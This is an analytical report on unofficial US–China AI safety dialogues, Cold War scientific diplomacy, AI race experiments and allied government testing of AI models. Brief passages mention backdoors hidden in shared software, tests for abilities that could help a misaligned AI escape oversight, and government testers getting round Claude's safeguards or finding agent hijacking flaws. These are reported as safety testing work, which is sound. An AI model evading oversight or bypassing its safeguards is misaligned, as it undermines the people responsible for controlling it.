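A group becomes more useful when it moves from principles to technical details, but it is also more likely to reveal sensitive information. Guest and Williams identify two hazards in a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank in Washington.

They call the first "proliferation", meaning the spread of knowledge about how to build AI that is better for attacking others or has both civilian and military uses. Safety research can include such knowledge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people judge a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This makes the model easier to control and less likely to do harm, but also more useful for whatever its owner wants, including weapons. Research into how models work internally also seems to have helped developers build models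 that can handle longer texts.

The other hazard is "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which a rival learns how advanced a country's AI is against the wishes of that country's government. A participant might reveal this deliberately, hoping to build trust, or accidentally, for instance by explaining which research their company is funding. The rival could use the information to find a weakness, such as an unreliable AI system in a power grid, or might act more boldly once it knew what it faced. Formal models give conflicting results on whether disclosure intensifies a race, so Guest and Williams regard national security as the stronger reason for caution.

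They therefore look for topics that people can discuss without secret technical details. Participants can compare their experience of outside audits, risk assessments and national regulation, or discuss which lines developers should never cross. They can also discuss possible routes to an AI catastrophe and what recently published research implies about them.

Guest and Williams also recommend discussing technical methods that make AI safer without making it much more capable, such as detecting when a system behaves abnormally, stopping it from seeking too much influence, and keeping several systems safe when they interact. They suggest that participants discuss how to govern tests, but share technical details only of tests for abilities that could help a misaligned AI escape human oversight. They leave out tests of the ability to make weapons, presumably because a good test could also serve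 as a guide to making them.

The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary fits these rules well because it uses definitions that governments have already published. Invented scenarios are also fairly safe if nobody explains how a real weapon works. The Thailand group planned to discuss AI and chemical or biological weapons next, which is riskier. Participants could discuss how to keep terrorists away from such tools, but a detailed account of how a model helps to design a pathogen would help people who want to make one.

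Guest and Williams exclude espionage from their analysis, though it is an obvious danger when former officials travel to meet a rival's experts. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumes that somebody at every meeting is collecting information on the Americans. The official does not mind, because the group wants its message to reach Beijing and an intelligence report is a quick way to send it. This is sensible as long as participants reveal only what they intend to.

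Experts who keep to safe topics and discuss only public information cannot tell a worried rival whether a particular company really carries out the tests it has promised. Reassuring the rival would require a way to check this without exposing the company's secrets.

### Where rivals could do research together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers which joint research would carry little risk. The risks considered are that the research would advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum and Bengio is a co-author, so some of the people who made this assessment also run dialogues.

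They judge work on verification and on shared protocols to be less challenging for rivals than work on infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area | Example | Why it is easier or harder | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (easier) | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | It can confirm a claim that both sides already know about | Inspectors may learn about chips or security systems |
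| Protocols (easier) | A common definition of an AI incident | Experts write down what both sides already know | A country may shape the standard to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure (harder) | A shared computing cluster for safety research | The same machines and software can serve many purposes | Someone may misuse or tamper with them |
| Evaluations (harder) | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Good tests may use techniques that bring out a model's full ability | The test may reveal secrets or give developers a target |

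Verification ranks well because it can be narrow. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector might likewise be able to confirm how much computing power an AI company had used without seeing its model. If two rivals build the checking tools together, each has more reason to trust the results. A dishonest partner could try to leave itself a way to cheat, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

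Protocols avoid most technical risks, since rivals can agree on how developers should report accidents without access to each other's systems. The danger is political, because states and companies have often used international standards to promote their own interests, according to Bucknall and colleagues, who argue that the most important standards bodies still work well. They count incident definitions as protocols, which supports choosing that topic for unofficial talks.

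They are cautious about evaluations because a rival can use some testing techniques to improve its own models. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers. An evaluator needs such techniques to find out the worst a model could do. Joint tests can also require access to the models themselves. These problems are much smaller when the test looks for false or biased answers, or when researchers study what makes a test reliable.

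The ranking is only a rough guide, because differences within an area can be larger than those between areas. A shared computing cluster is risky, but open-source software for running tests is not very sensitive, and Britain and Singapore have already published some. Bucknall and colleagues say that rivals need not avoid the two harder areas. The National Committee's delegates chose a safer part of evaluation when they asked for comparable methods.

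Bucknall and colleagues rank the areas by risk and do not try to measure the benefits. Verification could be very valuable, because a developer that can check a rival's promise has less reason to fear being cheated. But methods for proving that software behaves correctly do not yet work for large language models or complex autonomous agents, and methods for tracking chip use are at an early stage. Protocols are easier to produce, but a developer can sign one and ignore it.

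In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of its "permissive action links", locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States benefited from Soviet weapons being harder to set off by mistake, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American bombs worked. An AI safety technique is a good candidate for sharing if the country sharing it would benefit from a rival using it and can explain it without revealing how its own AI systems work.

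Some researchers cooperate outside any dialogue, by writing papers together. American and Chinese researchers co-write more papers than researchers from any other two countries, and China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. However, most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author.

### Who is missing

Few of the people at these meetings work for the companies that build the most advanced models. An Anthropic researcher signed the Venice statement, and the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed the Beijing one. But *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists no signatories from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The National Committee's delegates asked for AI companies to join future dialogues so that the talks would not lose touch with the industry.

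Companies have taken part in a different kind of meeting. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a document on AI safety research, has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. Others came from Britain's AI Security Institute and a Singaporean government agency, so the exchange was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II. A company may find it easier to send researchers to a large scientific meeting in Singapore than to a private discussion of military AI with Chinese strategists.

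These dialogues exclude serving military officers because they are officials. Retired officers attend instead and can speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date. Shanahan retired in about 2020, before companies released the chatbots that armies now use. The China–Europe group recommends inviting people from defence and foreign policy institutions as observers. People who might have to handle an accident could then hear the discussion, but if they were serving officials, the dialogue would become a Track 1.5 meeting.

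Three of the series include only Americans and Chinese. Meserole defends this by noting that rules on nuclear weapons began between two superpowers and then spread to other countries. That precedent fits AI less well, because private companies in several countries develop it and anyone can download many of the models. The National Committee's delegates suggested inviting Britain, Canada and Singapore, which all already have experts in IDAIS, to discuss extreme risks. No IDAIS signatory is listed with an institution in Africa, Latin America or India. In Brookings, Edelman says that countries with fewer resources feel they receive AI rules they did not help write, and he noticed at the UN how much they want to take part.

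## Whether unofficial talks change official policy

American and Chinese experts have produced a glossary, a list of red lines and draft standards for testing military AI. None of this binds an army or a company until a government acts on it. Transfer, the passage of ideas, drafts or contacts from an unofficial dialogue into official policy, is much easier to claim than to prove. If experts recommend something in March and two presidents announce it in November, the experts may have persuaded the presidents, both groups may have reacted to the same events, or the presidents may have decided before the experts met.

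### Four routes into government

An idea can reach a government in four main ways, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Route | How the idea travels | Evidence that it worked | What coincidence would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking office | A participant joins the government | Records of the person promoting an idea that they first met in the dialogue | The government hired someone who already held that view |
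| Briefings | A participant reports to officials | A dated memo containing the argument, followed by a change of position | Officials heard the same argument from their own staff or from foreign diplomats |
| Borrowed text | Officials copy or endorse a draft | Distinctive wording, or a decision that names the draft | Both texts drew on an older document |
| Shared vocabulary | Officials use terms that experts have already compared | Official texts that adopt the experts' particular definitions | Everyone in the field already used the terms |

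The influence of unofficial talks on official policy is easiest to prove when an official document borrows text from an unofficial one, because anyone can compare the two. Career histories are the easiest evidence to over-interpret. For example, Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation at the official talks in Geneva in 2024, had earlier been a fellow at Brookings, but that does not show that he took part in its dialogue with Tsinghua or learned anything from it.

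Even when an idea from unofficial talks clearly reached a government, it may have made no difference to policy. A minister might adopt a dialogue's proposal a week before her own staff would have recommended the same thing. To rule this out, historians need the government's internal papers, and those on AI will probably stay closed for decades. Some Soviet papers from the Cold War are now public, so it is easier to test whether unofficial talks changed policy in that period.

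### Pugwash and missile defence

When the Pugwash Conferences began in 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy. Supporters credit the meetings with helping to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited each superpower to two sites for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

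The case for the treaty was surprising, because governments would have to give up a means of defending their own people. American scientists argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. If one side could stop half the missiles fired at it, the other could build twice as many. Defences would also make a crisis more dangerous by rewarding whoever struck first, since the attacker's defences would then have to stop only the missiles the enemy had left.

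In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler describes the American arms controllers as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and whom officials accept as authorities. They helped to think through American bargaining positions, proposed ways to verify an agreement and passed their ideas to the Soviet Union. Many also made policy alongside politicians and officers. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, for example, attended a Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960 and joined the Kennedy White House weeks later. But Kennedy already knew both men, and the argument against missile defence came from Americans, so officials in Washington did not need a dialogue with Soviet scientists to hear it.

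How the argument reached Soviet leaders is a harder question. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista argues that Americans convinced influential Soviet scientists, who then convinced the leadership. His account challenges the common view that activists and scientists had a negligible influence in Moscow. Rani tests it step by step in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*.

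There is strong evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to informal meetings in between. Those meetings took place outside the conferences, but friendships formed through Pugwash made them possible. Soviet scientists could also have read the argument in American journals, but there it was framed in terms of American interests. In person, people they trusted could explain why limits would be good for the Soviet Union too.

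What the scientists told their leaders is much less clear. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who took part in later exchanges with Soviet scientists, wrote in 1989 that two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, helped persuade their government. HSFK, a peace research institute in Frankfurt, credits Pugwash and a smaller Soviet–American study group with a "radical change" in Moscow's position. But Rani finds very little evidence that the scientists appealed directly to leaders, although they had the connections to do so. The Soviet government also had other ways to learn what the scientists thought. Officials attended a meeting of the study group in December 1967, and one Soviet Pugwash participant was a KGB agent who could have reported to the leadership.

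Soviet leaders also heard the argument directly from American officials. In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who angrily rejected it. This weakens the case for Pugwash's influence, because the idea would have reached Moscow without it. But Kosygin's reaction also shows that hearing the idea from a rival's defence secretary was not enough to persuade him, and he may have listened more willingly to Soviet scientists.

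By the time the treaty could be negotiated, Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with Washington, and their own missile defence programme was going badly. If they had concluded that the technology would never work, they would have given up almost nothing by limiting it. Rani thinks it about equally likely that they were still optimistic, in which case the scientists' warnings would have been crucial. So there is at best an even chance that Pugwash changed the outcome. A reader of the study objected that this is hard to reconcile with calling the case a "big win" for Track II.

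Rani says that Pugwash was probably needed for Moscow to propose extensive limits, but not for the treaty itself. The Americans had mixed motives too. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the treaty's supporters pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage all at once. A country's signature therefore does not prove that it had accepted the scientists' reasoning. Soviet officials used the language of strategic stability, but perhaps only because the Americans would understand it.

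Historians may never settle this. *Pugwash literature review report* (Rubinson, 2019) lists the privacy of the conferences and the organisation's complex structure among the obstacles to research, and Kraft (2018) describes knowledge of its work as "far from complete". Another reader of Rani's study also pointed out that the most famous success is little help in understanding a typical dialogue. Rani replies that the case was meant to show how much a dialogue can achieve at its best.

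The treaty did little to slow the arms race directly. The Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a defence against a full-scale attack. Rani thinks the treaty's main benefit was that it improved relations and made later agreements easier. A dialogue may therefore change policy without having much effect on the competition.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

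A 1986 agreement to monitor nuclear tests is much better documented. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions, because the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections the United States demanded. In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, unilaterally stopped Soviet testing. President Reagan refused to follow, citing doubts about verification.

That October Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and friend of Gorbachev, told von Hippel that Moscow would let foreigners place seismometers around its main test site in Kazakhstan. *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) gives the participants' account of what followed. On 28 May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed to set up three seismic stations around the main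 test site in each country. They wanted to show that verification was "not an obstacle" to a test ban, according to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986).

*The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Kremlin documents to show that the Soviet military strongly opposed the project. The leadership approved it anyway. In *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), dated 9 July, the Central Committee of the ruling Communist Party told the foreign ministry to inform Washington that the Soviet government supported the scientists' agreement and was ready to help carry it out. The Americans began setting up their first station the same day. A government had endorsed an unofficial text by name six weeks after the scientists signed it, which is the kind of evidence missing for Pugwash.

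The documents also show that the leadership wanted publicity in return. The resolution ordered the party's propaganda department to publicise the project with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations. An American seismologist quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *UC San Diego Seismologists* had suspected that the Soviets had more than scientific motives, and the order supports that suspicion. To satisfy the military, the scientists agreed to turn off the monitors if Soviet testing resumed, so the stations could not have measured the explosions that a test ban would prohibit.

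The Americans were trying to influence their government from outside, but Velikhov, their main Soviet partner, already advised his. He was vice-president of the state academy and counselled the Central Committee on weapons. When reporters asked about the project that July, he said it was non-governmental because Washington had not proposed official cooperation (*Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*).

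The stations soon became part of the debate in Congress. On 8 August Congressman Edward Markey displayed the first recording on the floor of the House of Representatives. The House voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided that the Soviet halt continued. Christopher Paine, who had drafted test-ban legislation, recalls in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that the vote surprised even its supporters. He links it to Gorbachev's moratorium and the monitoring agreement. The project probably had some influence on the vote, because it had removed an objection that opponents could otherwise have raised.

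But the House's provision did not become law, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *It's Encouraging* pointed out that Moscow approved the project shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification. That timing is consistent with the scientists having helped, but the governments could have reached the same agreement without them. Von Hippel and colleagues also connect the project both to the 1992 American law that led to the end of US testing and to the 1996 test-ban treaty. By 1992, however, the Soviet Union had collapsed, which weakened the case for new weapons far more than the project did.

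The results may have been limited because verification was not the real problem. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, write that unreliable monitoring had long been a cause of distrust but also "a pretext for delay". Better seismology could reduce the distrust and made the pretext harder to defend, but it could not persuade a government that wanted to go on testing to stop.

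### When officials said no

Velikhov's next proposal failed, although he still had a friend in power. In 1985 the Pentagon had claimed that the Soviet Union possessed two lasers able to attack satellites, and had published a drawing of one firing into the sky from the Sary Shagan test range. Velikhov knew the claim was false. On 7 February 1987 he wrote to Gorbachev suggesting that he invite Americans to inspect the range. Central Committee staff warned that visitors would soon notice how old the equipment was. Hoffman's documents show that the committee rejected the idea five days later.

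The scientist had the same contacts in both cases, but his idea for foreign seismometers succeeded because it helped Gorbachev defend a moratorium he had already announced, whereas opening a laser range would have embarrassed the military by revealing that Soviet technology was far behind, and that idea failed. Rani similarly concludes that Pugwash scientists had influence because leaders were already inclined towards what they proposed.

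Velikhov did take Americans to Sary Shagan in July 1989, when the Soviet leadership had become more open. Von Hippel saw lasers no stronger than the industrial models on sale in the West. That month the same group of scientists tested radiation detectors on a Soviet cruiser carrying a nuclear-armed cruise missile, to see whether inspectors could detect a warhead on board. Several methods worked at close range, but officials did not adopt them for missiles of this kind. When the superpowers signed their next big arms treaty in 1991, they left these missiles to separate declarations without inspections.

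### The statement on nuclear weapons

The best candidate for an official policy influenced by the unofficial AI dialogues is Biden and Xi's commitment, made in Lima in November 2024, to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had discussed the same principle. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* claims that their talks "helped lay the groundwork" for the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits that meeting with producing a later agreement. Together, the two claims would connect the unofficial talks to the presidents' statement.

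The link between the unofficial talks and the official meeting in Geneva is weak. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, calls the meeting "shambolic" and says in a Brookings publication that the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. If five years of unofficial talks prepared the governments for Geneva, they prepared them poorly. The experts may still have helped persuade officials that such a meeting was worth holding.

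The wording of the Lima commitment also has an obvious official source, so Biden did not need an unofficial dialogue to suggest the idea. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024, days before the Geneva meeting, a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to make a commitment like the one made by the US, Britain and France.

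Unofficial talks may have mattered more in Beijing. Chinese officials had to decide whether the American request was sincere or a trap, and the Tsinghua experts, who also do research for Chinese ministries, had spent years hearing Americans explain their concerns. A memo from those experts advising the foreign ministry to accept would be strong evidence that the talks influenced official policy, but no such memo is public.

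### The 2026 dialogue

The presidents agreed on a new official dialogue in May 2026. Earlier that year, Brookings had published a common understanding from its talks with Tsinghua about the danger of terrorists and other non-state actors using AI. After the May summit, Bessent named the same danger as a subject for the official talks. This sequence is consistent with the idea having passed from the unofficial talks to the official ones, and the subject they share is more specific than "AI safety".

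The match is still too general to prove anything. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments that spring, so they could easily have chosen to start with terrorism without any expert suggesting it. The case would be stronger if officials had copied a distinctive phrase from the Brookings text or if a Treasury memo cited the text.

The effect of unofficial talks on official vocabulary can be checked more directly. The Brookings–Tsinghua group published its glossary in 2024, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks discussed the importance of shared terminology in CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026). But when the two governments announced their dialogue in September 2026, they used different names for the technology and left "incident" undefined. They did not use the glossary in these texts, where shared definitions would have been most useful. It covers military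 terms, so negotiators may not have thought it relevant.

The sequence of official decisions also suggests that politics matters more than preparation. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that experts already discuss many of the technical issues in unofficial meetings, and that the main obstacles are political. Xiao helps run the dialogue with Brookings, so she has reason to emphasise its achievements. Yet her account implies that unofficial work was ready during the two years when officials did not meet, and that it could not get them to resume talks.

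Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), thinks official talks matter because they show Chinese institutions that the leadership has given "that kind of green light" for engagement. If he is right, experts' ideas may reach officials only after the leadership has approved engagement. Track II talks could then contribute ideas to an official dialogue but could not start one.

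### What former negotiators think is possible

For an idea to move from unofficial talks into policy, officials must also believe it could work. In a poll for the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, former US diplomat Jay Kimmel compared the views of seven former American officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden and six people involved in unofficial (Track II) work on AI safety.

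Both groups rated twelve possible topics for an official AI dialogue from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress, given the many ways such talks fail. Value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel took the topics from press coverage of the planned dialogue and from a study of promising subjects for US–China talks.

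The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the Track II participants saw the topics as more urgent. They disagreed more about what was possible. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, on which the presidents had already reached an agreement, and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

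When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

- the risk that AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- dangers from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

In all these cases except nuclear risk, both governments would mainly be protecting themselves from third parties. Slowing the race between their own developers would require a different kind of agreement, and nothing in the results suggests that negotiators consider it feasible.

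The poll is too small to support precise conclusions. If one of the seven former officials had rated a topic two points higher, the average would have risen by about 0.3, perhaps enough to move the topic past the halfway mark. Kimmel found his respondents through professional contacts and referrals and did not poll Chinese negotiators, whose views matter just as much for feasibility.

The gap between the groups may also exist because former officials know more about how talks fail, having watched China suspend dialogues over Taiwan and ignore a crisis line. But most of their experience comes from before AI agents began breaking into companies, and they may instead be underestimating how much such events change what governments will accept. People who give years to unofficial talks are likely to believe in them. Kimmel concludes that experts need to explain their proposals better to officials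 who have sat through many failed negotiations.

### The case against unofficial talks

Critics of engagement with China say that talking gives a rival time. According to Kimmel, they argue that Beijing has little reason to concede anything, because long negotiations delay changes it does not want. They can point to a 2015 agreement in which the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking. It was short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Semafor found that scepticism about the new AI talks did not follow party lines, and that some sceptics thought the talks could backfire.

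Edelman, of the Brookings dialogue, answers that its members only explore ideas, while governments keep "total deniability" and can walk away. Unofficial talks therefore give nobody a formal reason to wait. Hass accepts that official talks can waste time, and wants diplomats to agree on an agenda before they meet. Xiao suggests that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, which is harder to defend against the critics because it is the kind of delay they fear. So far, talking does not seem to have stopped the United States from acting. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit in November, and the summit went ahead.

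A different objection is that Chinese participants may only repeat their government's position. In Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, Karman Lucero, a China scholar at Yale, writes that few people in China now dare to contradict national policy, and that technology executives have had little say since the government cracked down on their industry in 2021 and 2022. A foreign expert could therefore mistake a prepared statement for a sign of agreement and report it that way at home.

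Lucero still supports unofficial talks and considers them often necessary in preparing official agreements, because Chinese experts argue constantly among themselves, if not in public. Lucero's example is cooperation against fentanyl, but there the unofficial talks and police work followed an agreement between Biden and Xi. The example shows that experts can usefully help carry out a political decision, but not that they help prepare one.

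Edelman thinks even a cautious remark can be informative. He was struck to hear from Beijing that technology was moving faster than the Chinese government could manage, because Americans often say this about their own government but Chinese speakers rarely do. Xiao says experts can disagree openly only in safe venues, where taking part will not endanger their employers or future travel. She has gently criticised Beijing in public for not setting out a clear agenda for the official talks.

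The Soviet record gives some support to both sides. Moscow chose its Pugwash delegates, watched them and hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. Yet the head of its delegation changed his mind about missile defence, and at a conference in 1967 a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official openly disagreed about it. Soviet leaders noticed the dispute, so the surveillance that discouraged frankness may also have helped the scientists' views reach them.

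Experts may also agree because they resemble one another. Two computer scientists who trained in similar departments and already fear advanced AI may agree where their governments do not. Adler's epistemic community has the same weakness, since its members were effective because they shared beliefs. Kimmel's poll suggests that the problem is real, because the people who attend unofficial talks were more hopeful than those who had negotiated for a government. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event covered by China Daily that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage. His reasons were that the two countries see the risks differently and that negotiators lack the data they need.

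Xiao sees the gap between experts and officials as a reason for more contact. Companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to act on it, so each needs the other. Edelman also thinks officials need outside ideas. These replies work if a dialogue is meant to develop ideas, since similar people can still invent a good test or find an error in a definition, but they fail if its organisers present agreement among the participants as evidence that two governments could agree.

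Organisers could reduce this danger by inviting some sceptics, such as retired trade negotiators who have seen agreements with China collapse. Washington could also help by taking up Kimmel's suggestion to ask for public comments on the AI talks, as it did in 2026 when planning a trade board with China. Experts would then have to make their case to officials who were not already convinced, and outsiders could later use the written submissions to check which ideas the government had taken from them.

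## What sharing information with allies has achieved

Governments that trust each other can share what they know about dangerous AI without waiting for the United States and China to agree. Supporters claim that exchanging test results, safety techniques and incident reports will also make each ally less tempted to cut back on safety.

For that to be true, the information must reach an ally in time, someone who controls a model must act on it, and the pressure to cut corners must fall as a result. Outsiders can check whether the information arrived, and sometimes whether a developer changed something. They can hardly ever observe the pressure, because a company that decides against a shortcut usually leaves no record of having considered it.

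It is also unclear which allies face this temptation. Most of the leading developers outside China are American companies, and they compete most closely with each other. Kenya and Australia have no comparable developer that could lower its standards. Information sharing between governments can therefore ease the race only indirectly, by changing what American companies know or what foreign governments demand of them.

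### Experiments and games

No known study isolates how sharing information among allies affects AI safety. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of research questions, leaves open whether sharing safety research could reduce racing between nations.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) came closest to testing it in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and analysed the choices of 338 players, each running a company in a race against one other. In every round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely, advance one and a half steps and earn more money. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, but a winner who had played unsafely might lose everything. This risk was higher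 the more often the winner had played unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always choose the safe option can each expect 59 units. Two who always choose the unsafe option can each expect 61 if the maximum risk is 10%, but only 7 if it is 90%. Even so, players in the 90% group often chose the unsafe option.

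Before collecting their data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a player's attitude to risk would matter. Neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns and found that the most reliable predictor was the rival's last move. When the players were level, a player who had just played safely had about 1.9 times the odds of playing unsafely next if the rival had just been unsafe rather than safe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the strength of this result varied with the analysis.

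All the players could see their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk, so the experiment cannot compare openness with secrecy. It also had no alliances. But it suggests that sharing more information could encourage allies either to be careful or to cut corners, depending on which they see each other doing.

Nobody appears to have run an experiment that directly tests how sharing between allies affects both them and an outsider in a race. Such an experiment would need at least three players, two of them allies. The experimenter could let some allies, chosen at random, see each other's test results or buy safety more cheaply, and then compare their races with others in which nobody shared.

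Simulation games offer richer situations but weaker evidence. In "Intelligence Rising", teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with eight to twelve players. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a strong research programme cheated.

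No team in the games ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator almost always offered the choice. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. These players almost certainly knew about the danger, but that was not enough to make them careful. Teams had the best chance of a good outcome when they built trust early and backed their agreements with strict verification.

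The games cannot show how often real governments would cheat, because players lose nothing real if there is a disaster in the game, the rules reward winning, and the facilitator settles many outcomes by judgement or dice. The facilitators also designed the game, found most of the groups by word of mouth and wrote the paper. They had filled in report forms for only 17 of the games.

The game's usual players also include no allied state. The designers tried adding other actors in early versions and found that those without advanced AI research, or direct authority over it, had little effect on the outcome. This may be realistic, but a game about inventing AI may understate the influence of countries that buy it.

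### Two joint tests

The American and British AI safety institutes tested two models before their release in late 2024 and gave each developer the findings before it released its model. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) examined how well an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled biology, hacking and software development, and whether users could get round its safeguards. They then tested OpenAI's o1 for the same three abilities.

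The tests were less joint than the name suggests. US AISI and UK AISI describe their tests of o1 as separate but complementary. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that only the American biology results for Claude were public. The British institute may have shared its own results privately, but other allies could not learn from them.

The institutes' separate tests of o1 gave different results for its hacking ability. o1 solved more of the American institute's challenges than any of the earlier models it was compared with, but an earlier model did better on one set of British tasks. Both results can be right because the institutes used different tasks and different software to run the models. A government that had seen only one result might have misjudged how far o1 had advanced.

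Neither developer is known to have delayed or changed its release because of these tests. In most of its attempts, the American institute got round the Claude safeguards it tested, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The release was not necessarily reckless, since other companies' safeguards had similar weaknesses and this version of Claude was much less capable than today's models. But the case shows that two allied governments can find a problem together and still have no power to delay a release.

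Later testing did lead to changes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said the same month that it had redesigned its safeguards in response to one method government testers found for getting around them, because a simple patch would have left similar methods open.

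These are the companies' own accounts, but they are specific, and admitting a serious flaw is poor publicity. They are the best evidence that the institutes have improved safety. They are weaker evidence that sharing among allies helped, because either institute could have reported a flaw to the developer without telling the other. They also do not show that the companies felt less pressure from competitors. Fixing a flaw in a day barely slows a company down, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done about one that took three months to fix.

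A test that finds no problems would not prove that a model is safe, either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the British institute's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. It also reports an argument that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about viruses well without being able to help a beginner make one. An ally that receives a high score from another still has to decide how to respond.

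### The network of testing institutes

The institutes formed a wider network in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says that in December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), dropping the word "safety", and that Britain became its coordinator.

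Members have held three joint testing exercises. The second tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes this exercise and does not list the United States among the participants. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) covers the third, on AI agents.

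| Exercise | Who led it | What members tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, invented facts and use of several languages | Small differences in method can change a model's score |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Two downloadable models in ten languages | Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and automated graders did not always agree with people |
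| July 2025 | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan | AI agents, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking | How to run such tests; members did not set out to rank the models |

Anyone could already download the models in the first two exercises, so the results could not have affected their release. The members wanted to see whether institutes in different countries would get the same answer from the same test, which they need to know before they can rely on each other's results. If Japan and Canada score the same model differently because one of them allows it more attempts, a company can quote whichever score it prefers.

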